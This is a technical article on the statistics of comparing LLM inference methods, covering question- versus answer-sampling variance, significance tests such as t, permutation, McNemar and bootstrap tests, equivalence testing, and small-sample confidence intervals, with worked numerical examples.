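Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent right-or-wrong draws would, especially for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Their statistical model gives each agent a single ability and each task a single difficulty, so some of this excess variation may arise because different tasks are hard for different agents. That would not widen the spread across one agent's runs.

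### Why pooling all the answers is wrong

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the question-sampling variance as a share of the total variance. It is also the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same question. An ICC of 1 means that the method always succeeds or always fails on each question, so a second run adds no information. An ICC of 0 means that all questions are equally hard for the method, so a second attempt at an old question is as informative as a first attempt at a new one. In the example the ICC is 0.151/0.201, or 0.75, close to the median of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues measured. A rough estimate takes little data. Zhou and colleagues used two runs on half of their problems to estimate the ICC on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs.

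*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. In its example, two agents both score 73%, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. On 100 questions, the SD of accuracy across runs would be 2.6 percentage points for the more consistent agent and 3.7 for the other.

They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but a real gain can lower the ICC. Suppose a method always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, which gives 50% accuracy and an ICC of 1. A method that still always solves the first half and has an even chance on each of the rest would average 75% accuracy, but its ICC would be only 0.33.

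The ICC also shows how wrong an error bar can be if all N × R answers are pooled as if they were independent, which Miller warns against. The pooled variance, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (N × R), includes the question-sampling variance divided by R. This makes it too small for new questions, because repeated runs don't reduce question-sampling variance, and too large for a fixed benchmark, where that variance shouldn't be included. In the 500-question example, the pooled SE is 1.2 points, while the correct SE is 1.8 points for new questions and 0.6 for the same 500 questions.

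The pooled error bar is too narrow for new questions by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1) × ICC), and too wide for the fixed benchmark by a factor of 1/√(1 − ICC). Zhou and colleagues found that both factors were about 2 with five runs. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 for new questions and 4.1 for the fixed benchmark. When they simulated data resembling three of their models, the pooled interval contained the true accuracy on new questions only 60% to 72% of the time. It almost always contained the true accuracy on the fixed benchmark, but was far wider than necessary.

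The more runs there are per question, the more the pooled formula understates the standard error for new questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula for the standard error of an agent's accuracy, although they give the correct decomposition later in the paper. In one of their experiments, most models made 64 attempts at each of 50 questions, and the lowest ICC was about 0.50. With 64 attempts per question and that ICC, the pooled formula would make the error bar for new questions 5.7 times too narrow.

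The mistake is easy to avoid. For new questions, Miller first averages the R results on each question, then calculates the standard error from the N question averages. For the fixed benchmark, the squared standard error is the answer-sampling variance divided by N × R.

### What happens when the temperature is lowered

Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely. Miller advises against doing this to try to get a more precise score, unless the lower temperature is itself being studied.

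His example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance p of answering correctly at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the question-sampling variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the answer-sampling variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. At T = 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on questions where p was above 0.5 and always wrong where p was below. The answer-sampling variance disappears, but the question-sampling variance triples to 1/4.

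The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, because accuracy is 50% at both. Lowering the temperature therefore does not make a single run's estimate of accuracy on new questions more precise, and it also means that more runs no longer help. On 300 such questions, the SE is 1.8 points with ten runs at T = 1, compared with 2.9 points with any number of runs at T = 0.

Lowering the temperature can also change accuracy. In another of Miller's examples, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and moving from T = 1 to T = 0 raises accuracy from 67% to 75% and increases the question-sampling variance about fivefold.

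Real models show a similar shift. Wang measured the variance of differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do. Answer-sampling variance was the larger component at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling variance was the larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, Miller uses a better method to remove the answer-sampling variance, which is to read the probability of the correct token directly from the model and use it as the question's score. This gives the same average as infinitely many runs at the original temperature. The method doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

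### What reruns never vary

Neither question-level results nor the spread of run scores can reveal errors from the prompt, the scoring procedure or the surrounding software, because these normally stay the same in every run.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured some of this hidden variation. In one test, three LLMs judged whether 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%, so an error bar based only on reruns would have left out almost all of the uncertainty.

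More data can make such an error bar more misleading. Messing used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the true value. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained this value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The added comparisons narrowed the interval but did not correct the small error specific to that judge and prompt.

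The effect of prompt wording is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on which prompts count as versions of the same test. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which needs no judge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt, but including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

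*Brittlebench* (2026) adds changes to the prompt as a third source of variance, alongside questions and runs. Messing cites its finding that such changes explain nearly half the variance in performance. But the experiment had only one run for each question and wording, so this share also includes variation between answers to the same prompt. Separating that variation from the effect of wording would require at least two runs of each wording.

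An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The benchmark's leaderboard calculates its intervals from repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Messing's re-analysis found that these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but that no pair stays separate after also allowing for variation between tasks and between the programs that supply a model with tools and instructions. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

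These problems affect a comparison of two inference methods less than they affect a single accuracy figure. If both methods use the same prompt and judge, an error that shifts both scores equally cancels out of the difference. The difference still includes any error that favours one method. For example, a judge that gives answers higher scores for being long would favour the method with longer answers in every run.

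## Tests for deciding whether one inference method beats another

Suppose a second method, B, answers the same 500 questions in three runs. The method from the earlier example is now method A. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | SD | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.2 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| B | 70.4 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

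A leads B by 1.33 points. The usual test for such data gives a p-value of 0.11, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine if the methods were equally accurate. The methods would still look clearly separated in a results table, where the entries would be "72.2 ± 0.5" and "70.9 ± 0.4", because the bottom of A's error bar (71.7) is above the top of B's (71.2).

### The t test on six run scores

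The two-sample t test divides the difference between the means by its standard error. If the runs are independent, the squared standard errors of the two means add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.53² + 0.37²), or 0.65 points. Then t is 1.33/0.65, or 2.06. Six scores and two estimated means leave four degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points.

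The test assumes that the runs are independent, that run scores are roughly normal, and that both methods have the same true SD. Welch's version drops the equal-SD assumption. With equal numbers of runs, it gives the same t but fewer degrees of freedom, here 3.6, which raises the p-value to 0.12. Both versions test for a difference on the fixed benchmark, because all six runs used the same 500 questions.

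The error bars mislead because bars of ±1 SE stop overlapping once the difference exceeds the sum of the two SEs, here 0.90 points, while significance requires a difference of 2.78 × 0.65, or 1.79 points. If two methods with three runs each have equal SEs and their bars just touch, the p-value is 0.23. Bars showing 95% intervals mislead in the opposite direction, because methods can differ significantly even when these intervals overlap. When two such intervals just touch, again with three runs each and equal SEs, the p-value is 0.004. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that reading overlap by eye "does not answer the question", and recommends an interval for the difference itself.

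### Shuffling the runs

A permutation test doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed. If the two methods were interchangeable, the labels "A" and "B" would be arbitrary, and any three of the six scores could equally well have been A's. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six. Only one, which gives A the three highest scores (73.0, 72.4 and 71.6), puts A further ahead than it actually was. That split, the actual one and their mirror images, in which B leads by the same amounts, are the four with a lead at least as large as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 4/20, or 0.20.

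A two-sided permutation test with three runs per method can never be significant at the 5% level, because even the most extreme result has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. This is true even if method A scores 90% in every run and method B scores 10%. The same limit applies to the Mann–Whitney test, which is a permutation test on ranks.

For runs that come in pairs, the corresponding test flips signs. If the methods were interchangeable, each difference between paired runs would be as likely to be positive as negative, so three pairs have 2³ = 8 equally likely sign patterns. The smallest p-value is then 2/8, or 0.25. More runs lower both limits quickly:

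| Runs per method | Smallest two-sided p, shuffling all runs | Smallest two-sided p, flipping signs of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) gives an example comparing two methods on five pairs of results, each pair from a separately trained model rather than a repeated run. One method had the lower error in three of the five pairs. The sign-flip test gave p = 0.75 and the paired t test gave p = 0.475. With five pairs, the sign-flip test couldn't have reached p = 0.05 whatever the data.

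The t test can give p-values below these limits because it assumes normally distributed scores, so it is the better choice for three run scores on a large benchmark. That assumption is weaker on a 30-problem contest, but a permutation test on three runs still can't replace the t test there.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often run both methods with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and pair the runs by seed. In the example, the three differences are 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 points. Their mean is still 1.33, but their SD is only 0.50, so the SE is 0.29 and t is 4.59. The paired t test has two degrees of freedom, so its p-value is 1 − 4.59/√(2 + 4.59²), or 0.044.

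The result depends on the order of the runs. If B's scores had come in the order 70.6, 70.4, 71.6, the differences would be 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8, and p would be 0.17. The six possible orders give p-values from 0.044 to 0.28, and only one is below 0.05. The pairing is therefore valid only if the researchers fixed it before they saw the scores. Someone who chooses the order afterwards, or decides to pair only after the unpaired test shows no significant difference, will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

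A pairing fixed in advance is valid but may not help. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, proves that pairing by seed reduces the variance of a difference only to the extent that the paired outcomes are correlated. The variance of A − B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). With three runs per method, pairing also halves the degrees of freedom from four to two, which raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30. If the SDs are equal, the correlation must therefore be above about 0.58 before the paired interval is typically narrower than the unpaired one.

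We have little reason to expect such a high correlation between two inference methods. In the study of simulations, a seed determines a whole training history, so one seed can give good results for every policy tested. With a fixed model, two methods may use a seed's random numbers in the same way until their answers first differ, but after that they use the same numbers to sample from different probabilities. A method that writes one answer shares hardly any random draws with one that votes over forty. Handling requests in a different order on the server can also stop the draws from matching.

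The correlation of 0.85 between the three pairs in the example is weak evidence for pairing, because two unrelated sets of three scores have a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 35% of the time. The results for individual questions offer a better check. If seeds link the two methods, A's first run should agree with B's first run on more questions than with B's second or third.

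Engineers can also create the link deliberately by giving two models the same source of randomness as they generate text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this procedure can reduce the number of samples needed to compare the models on benchmarks.

*RSCALE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses seed pairing to compare two ways of correcting the errors that arise when models skip some of their components to save computation. It tests both corrections on the same questions with seeds 0 to 7 and compares them using a paired t test with seven degrees of freedom. The new correction had a higher average over nine benchmarks with every seed on all five models. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the average gain was 3.73 points, with a 95% interval of 3.28 to 4.18. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, led to the same conclusion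 at the 5% level in every case.

The result of such a test still applies only to the questions used. Zhu and colleagues found a 4.5-point gain on AIME25 for the same model, with p below 0.001, but that p-value covers only the contest's 30 problems.

### The paired z test on 500 questions

So far the tests have used six numbers, but the six runs produced 3,000 results. As before, 75 questions had mixed results under method A, which gives an answer-sampling variance of 0.05. Suppose 45 did under method B, which gives 0.03, so the average per method is 0.04. For the fixed-benchmark target, the SE of the difference is

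√((0.05 + 0.03) / (500 × 3)) = 0.73 points

With the question-level SE, z is 1.33/0.73, or 1.83, and the p-value is 0.07. This SE is slightly larger than the 0.65 from the run scores, but the p-value is lower because the question-level SE is estimated precisely enough to use a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.78. The lead needed for significance is therefore 1.43 points instead of 1.79.

The new-question target needs one more quantity, the question-sampling variance of the difference. This measures how much A's true advantage varies from question to question. If A had exactly the same advantage on every question, it would be zero, and both targets would have the same SE. Usually a method helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose the variance is 0.02, which means that A's advantage in the chance of a correct answer typically varies by about 14 points either side of its average. The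 SE becomes

√((0.02 + 0.08/3) / 500) = 0.97 points

and the p-value rises to 0.17.

Miller calculates the difference between the two methods' scores on each question and treats the 500 differences as the data. With several runs, each method's score on a question is its average over the runs. In the example, the differences have an SD of 0.216, so the standard error is 0.216/√500, or 0.97 points. This gives the second figure without estimating the components separately, because the spread of the differences already includes both kinds of variation.

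Comparing the methods question by question makes the SE of their difference much smaller here. If one laboratory had published only A's accuracy with its new-question SE, and another only B's, a reader would have to treat the two as independent, and the difference would have an SE of 2.7 points and a p-value of 0.62. Most of that uncertainty comes from how hard the 500 questions are, which affects both methods and cancels when we subtract their scores. How much cancels depends on the correlation between the methods' scores across questions, which is 0.87 in the example. Scores from two inference methods that use the same model should usually be highly correlated.

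Averaging over runs then removes much of the noise that remains after pairing. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, the difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired comparison with one answer per question, and only 2 to 4 in a paired comparison with enough answers averaged.

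The paired z test assumes that the questions are independent and numerous enough for the average difference to be roughly normally distributed. Questions are not independent when they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or translations of one problem. Miller gives a standard error formula that accounts for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.44 to 1.34.

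### McNemar's test for single runs

With one run each of methods A and B, McNemar's test, from 1947, compares them using only the questions that exactly one method answered correctly. Let b be the number that only A answered correctly and c the number that only B answered correctly. If the methods are equally accurate, each of these questions is like a fair coin toss, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2.

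In their first runs, A answered 356 questions correctly and B answered 352. With the variances above, they would disagree on about 50 questions, say 27 that only A answered correctly and 23 that only B did. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method, a split at least this uneven would occur 67% of the time, so p is 0.67. The other 450 questions, on which the methods agree, don't affect the result.

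The exact version of McNemar's test works on small benchmarks, where a normal approximation may be unreliable. Suppose method A solves four contest problems out of 30 that method B misses, and B solves one that A misses. A leads by 10 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.375. If all the disagreements favour A, it needs at least six of them, a lead of 20 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

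An exact test on so few disagreements is conservative because its possible p-values are far apart. The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.22 instead of 0.375. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for 15 to 100 right-or-wrong questions, together with Bonett and Price's interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction. These recommendations apply to one run per method.

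In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied an exact McNemar test to inference methods that are supposed to leave accuracy unchanged. They made it one-sided because they only wanted to detect losses. A one-sided test halves the p-value when the new method scores lower, and is fair only if the direction was fixed beforehand.

When the same command was run twice with Llama-3.1 8B at temperature 0 on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the changes nearly cancelled and accuracy moved by 0.02 points. Storing some of the model's intermediate results in an 8-bit format changed 9.0% of the answers in this way and lowered accuracy by only 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.000017. A separate 8-bit version of the model changed almost as many, 8.7%, with no loss of accuracy. The number of changed answers therefore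 can't show whether a method is worse, which depends on whether more answers change from right to wrong than the reverse.

A significant result doesn't show what caused the difference either. Accuracy fell by 39 points for a 4-bit version of a larger model. Kübler and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they spot-checked the model in other software, and suspected a bug in the first program.

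### Why McNemar's test misleads on pooled runs

With three runs per method, each of A's runs can be paired with one of B's and the disagreements counted across all 1,500 pairs of results. The resulting p-value is unreliable because the test treats the disagreements as independent, when many of them come from the same questions. In the example, there might be 150 disagreements, 85 favouring A and 65 favouring B, which gives p = 0.12.

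As with pooled accuracy figures, the pooled SE of 0.82 points is too large for the fixed benchmark, where the correct SE is 0.73, and too small for new questions, where it is 0.97. If thirty runs per method gave the same 1.33-point lead, the pooled z would be about 5.2, which looks overwhelming, but the correct z for new questions would be 2.0.

Taking the majority result over three runs also gives one right-or-wrong outcome per question, so McNemar's test would be valid. However, the test would compare majority votes over three answers, which are different methods from A and B.

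### Permutation tests on questions

A permutation test can use the average over runs without these problems. Chandrahas includes one in the evalci library. The test takes the difference between the two methods on each question, flips its sign at random, and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. With three runs, we average each method's results on each question first and then flip the sign of the difference between those averages, so that all the results for a question swap method labels together.

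In the example, the sign-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.17, the same as the paired z test for new questions. It doesn't assume that the average difference is normally distributed, but it does assume that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the methods were equal. With 500 questions, this assumption rarely matters. The test also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. Kübler and colleagues recommend permutation tests for such scores, and found that on right-or-wrong scores they give p-values almost identical to those from McNemar's test.

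For the fixed benchmark, we can shuffle within questions instead. Each question has six results, three from each method, and we deal them at random into two groups of three. Shuffling has no effect on questions whose six results are all correct or all incorrect. In the example, this gives a p-value of about 0.09. This is a little higher than the 0.07 from the z test because shuffling assumes that the methods have the same chance of success on every question, while the z test assumes only that their average chances are equal.

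Three runs of each method are too few for a test that shuffles whole runs, because only 20 arrangements are possible. They are enough for a test that shuffles within questions, because 500 questions allow vastly more arrangements. This second test assumes that the answers to different questions are independent. If a disturbance shifts a whole run, that assumption fails and the p-value will be too small.

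### Bootstrap tests with two levels

The bootstrap can also use question-level results, and the obvious procedure resamples at two levels. For each resample, it draws 500 questions with replacement. Then, for each question drawn, it draws three times with replacement from A's three results and three times with replacement from B's three.

With three runs, a two-level bootstrap, which redraws both the questions and the answers, exaggerates the uncertainty. The three-run averages already contain answer-sampling noise, so redrawing the questions alone reproduces both that noise and the question-sampling variation. Redrawing the answers as well adds most of the answer-sampling noise a second time. In the example, the two-level bootstrap gives an SE of about 1.14 points instead of 0.97. The excess disappears as the number of runs grows.

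The remedy is to resample only the questions, keeping all the results for each question together. Chandrahas provides this option for repeated answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does the same for paraphrases of one question, whose answers are also correlated. Resampling whole questions assumes that the questions are independent, and it estimates how much the result would vary with a new set of questions.

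The opposite shortcut keeps the 500 questions fixed and redraws only the answers. This estimates the uncertainty on the fixed benchmark, but the estimate is too low. Each question has only three results to redraw from, so the redrawn results vary too little, as with redrawn run scores. The SE comes out at 0.60 points instead of 0.73, and the p-value at 0.025 instead of 0.07, so an insignificant difference looks significant. Multiplying the SE by √(3/2) corrects the underestimate. According to Arawjo, even the question bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow on fewer than 100 questions.

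### Mixed-effects and hierarchical Bayesian models

A statistical model can describe all 3,000 results at once. For each answer, it might set

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + method effect + question difficulty + question-specific method effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and modelling them keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The last two terms vary randomly between questions, usually following normal distributions with spreads estimated from the data. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines effects of specific interest with effects that vary at random.

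The question-specific method effect allows A to help on some questions and hurt on others. Leaving it out forces the change in log-odds to be the same for every question and usually makes the interval for new questions too narrow.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian models for analysing evaluation results, along with a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each value was before the data were seen. The result is an updated distribution called the posterior. The models can nest repeated answers within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within benchmarks. Estimates for groups with little data are pulled toward those for similar groups, which is called partial pooling. For example, a question answered correctly three times out of three gets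 an estimated chance of success somewhat below 100%.

This can be an advantage when some questions have more runs than others, when the questions come in groups, or when the study covers many methods and benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that averaging the repeats first, as a t test requires, discards information and tends to give overconfident results. Neither problem affects the comparison of A and B. Every question has three runs of each method, so the difference between the averages uses all the results, and the spread of the question differences includes the answer noise.

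Their comparison with conventional methods is also too harsh on t tests, which it lists as strictly valid only with large amounts of data. Student developed the test for small samples, assuming the data are normal. The comparison also suggests inferring a difference when two methods' intervals don't overlap, which has the same weakness as reading error bars by eye. This is unnecessary with a Bayesian model, which can give the posterior for the difference directly.

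That posterior gives the probability that A is better, which a p-value does not. With the new-question SE of 0.97 points and a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the probability is 92%. But a flat prior makes a 20-point advantage as plausible as a 1-point advantage. If experience suggests that such methods usually differ by about a point, a normal prior centred on zero with an SD of 1 point is more realistic, and the probability falls to 84%. With more data, the prior would matter less.

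The models also depend on the assumed distribution of question difficulty. Method A answered 323 questions correctly every time and 102 incorrectly every time. A normal distribution may fit such a lopsided benchmark poorly, so it is worth checking that the model reproduces the observed number of questions with mixed results.

The target depends on what researchers calculate from the model. The method effect is a difference in log-odds, not in accuracy. Averaging the predicted probabilities over the 500 questions gives the fixed-benchmark target, while averaging over the estimated distribution of questions gives the new-question target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, also uses mixed-effects models to estimate how hard individual questions are. A figure in NIST's announcement shows mixed-model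 estimates only for accuracy on the wider population of questions. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, it shows simple averages and other estimates that need no regression.

### Why a non-significant difference does not mean equality

The difference between A and B was not significant in any of the valid question-level tests, but this does not show that they are equally accurate. The 95% interval for new questions runs from −0.6 to 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a 3-point advantage for A.

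Mistaking a non-significant loss for no loss matters most for methods meant to give the same answers faster or with less memory. Examples are quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Under the strict checking rule, the output has the same probabilities as it would from the large model alone, apart from rounding. Looser rules are faster but don't guarantee this. If developers may call a method lossless whenever a test finds no significant loss, the easiest way to justify the label is to run a small, noisy evaluation.

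Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model that barely passes their test may still be slightly worse. For an 8-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B, they measured a drop of 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.13. The main p-value was 0.06, so the model passed at the 5% level, but the data don't rule out a loss of 0.4 points.

An equivalence test assumes that two methods differ and requires evidence that they don't differ by enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the new method is worse by more than the margin and one to reject the possibility that it is better by more than the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for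 the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% at one end.

Suppose B is a faster version of A and the margin is 1 point. The 90% interval for A's lead on new questions runs from −0.3 to 2.9 points, so the test doesn't show equivalence. The earlier tests didn't show a difference either, so the data are inconclusive. The test would show equivalence with a margin of 3 points, but only if the developers had chosen that margin before seeing the interval, and few people would call a 3-point loss negligible. If only losses matter, one of the two one-sided tests is enough, and statisticians call it a non-inferiority test. B would fail that too, because the interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

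Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, applied this approach to several ways of speeding up inference. An LLM judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Kaplan compared each fast method's rating with the average rating of two answers from the unmodified model, using an equivalence margin of 0.3 points fixed in advance. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 4-bit version differed by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.12, which is within the margin, so it was equivalent. A 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower and was clearly worse.

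A difference can be significant and still small enough to ignore. Under the strict rule, speculative decoding on Llama-3.1-8B was rated 0.14 points lower than the unmodified model, with an interval of −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant, but it lies inside the margin, so the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. The strict rule should not change the ratings at all, so Kaplan treated the result as a possible implementation fault but could not determine the cause.

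The 4-bit results for Qwen, split by subject, show the opposite case. On 40 Chinese prompts the difference was −0.16, with a 95% interval of −0.42 to 0.10. The difference is not significant, but the 90% interval extends to about −0.38, outside the margin. Kaplan writes that "not significantly different from zero" is not the same as "equivalent", yet claims in the abstract that the 4-bit version is indistinguishable from the original at a resolution of 0.3 points on Chinese as well as English. The data support that claim for English prose and for all subjects together, but not for Chinese alone.

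Kaplan also compared the two answers from the unmodified model with each other as if they came from different methods. The true difference is zero, so a result far from zero would reveal a fault in the judge or the analysis. The measured difference was −0.05, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.08. Researchers comparing accuracy can do the same check with six runs of one method by splitting them into two groups of three and testing one group against the other.

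Two methods with equivalent accuracy can still give different answers, as the 8-bit model with no loss of accuracy showed. The differences may leave a benchmark average unchanged but harm a user who relies on one kind of answer.

### Which test to use

The same six runs gave p = 0.044 when paired by seed, 0.07 for the 500 questions and 0.17 for new questions. Researchers therefore need to choose the target and the test before they see the results. Comparing several methods at once also requires correcting for the number of comparisons.

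| Question asked | Results available | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Is A better on these questions? | Only the run scores | Welch's t test |
| Is A better on these questions? | Run scores, paired in advance by seeds that link the methods | Paired t test |
| Is A better on these questions? | Every question, at least two runs per method | z test using answer-sampling variance, or shuffling within questions |
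| Is A better on questions of this kind? | Every question, one run per method | Exact or mid-p McNemar test |
| Is A better on questions of this kind? | Every question, several runs per method | Paired z test or sign-flip test on question averages |
| Is A better on questions of this kind? | Grouped questions or unequal numbers of runs | Clustered standard errors or a mixed-effects model |
| Is the faster method as good as the original? | Any of the above | Equivalence or non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance |

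## How small-sample intervals perform in simulation

Researchers don't know the true accuracy when they use real data, so they can't check whether a particular interval contains it. In a simulation, they choose the true accuracy, generate artificial results from it, calculate an interval, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of intervals that contain the true accuracy estimates the coverage. For a 95% interval and 1,000 simulated data sets, the SE of this estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, so a result of 94.3% is consistent with 95% coverage.

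A simulation shows how a procedure behaves under certain assumptions, but not whether real runs meet them. The simulations described here set each answer's chance of being correct and then generate the answers independently, so no disturbance shifts a whole run. In the example of 500 questions and three runs, such a disturbance with an SD of 2 points would lower the coverage of the question-level interval for the fixed benchmark from 95% to 62%.

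### One answer per question

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. The sizes count questions with one answer each, not runs, so a 500-question benchmark run three times is not an example of their smallest case.

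The usual interval, which relies on a normal approximation, contained the true accuracy too rarely at every sample size. With 100 questions, its coverage was 92.5% instead of 95%. Coverage was also too low for the percentile bootstrap, which resampled questions. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior performed well.

The normal interval fails most visibly when a model answers every question correctly, because the estimated SE is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results on the 15-problem AIME 2025 II contest, along with others that extended above 100%. The bootstrap interval also has no width in this case, because resampling 15 correct answers can only produce correct answers.

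Wilson's method, from 1927, avoids this by calculating the SE from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. If the true accuracy were 80%, the SE on 15 questions would be √(0.8 × 0.2/15), or 10.3 points, and a perfect score would lie 1.94 SEs above the truth. This is just under 1.96, so 80% stays in the interval. Solving for the values exactly 1.96 SEs away gives, for a score p̂ on N questions and z = 1.96,

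(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The centre of the interval is the score we would get by adding about two correct and two incorrect answers to the data. The Bayesian interval adds one of each and takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose parameters are the resulting numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Correct answers in one run | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
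|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 79.6% to 100% | 79.4% to 99.8% |
| 27 of 30 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% | 74.2% to 96.4% |
| 361 of 500 | 68.3% to 76.1% | 68.1% to 75.9% | 68.1% to 75.9% |

The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When the two match, a Bayesian interval has exactly the stated coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true accuracies clustered around 83%, 50% or 17%, and with fixed values of 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatched prior mainly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and this effect shrank as the number of questions grew.

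The Wilson interval needs no prior, and an independent study supports it. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated fixed accuracies from 50% to 95% with 10 to 250 observations. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% and fell to 89% at its lowest, with 11 observations and a true accuracy of 95%. With 20 observations at that accuracy, the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap both covered only 66%. Most of the misses occur because a model with 95% accuracy answers all 20 questions correctly 36% of the time, and both intervals then shrink to the single point 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

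### Where the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations with "a large number of questions" and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute this for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to calculate and no worse on large benchmarks, so they see little reason to risk the normal interval on small ones. They decline to name a benchmark size at which the normal interval becomes safe.

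The number of questions the normal interval needs depends on the model's accuracy. With 100 questions, the interval's coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution, is 94% when the true accuracy is 50%, but only 88% when it is 95%. With 500 questions and 95% accuracy, coverage is still only about 93%. The normal approximation requires enough correct answers and enough incorrect ones, and a model with 95% accuracy gets only about five of 100 questions wrong, which is too few.

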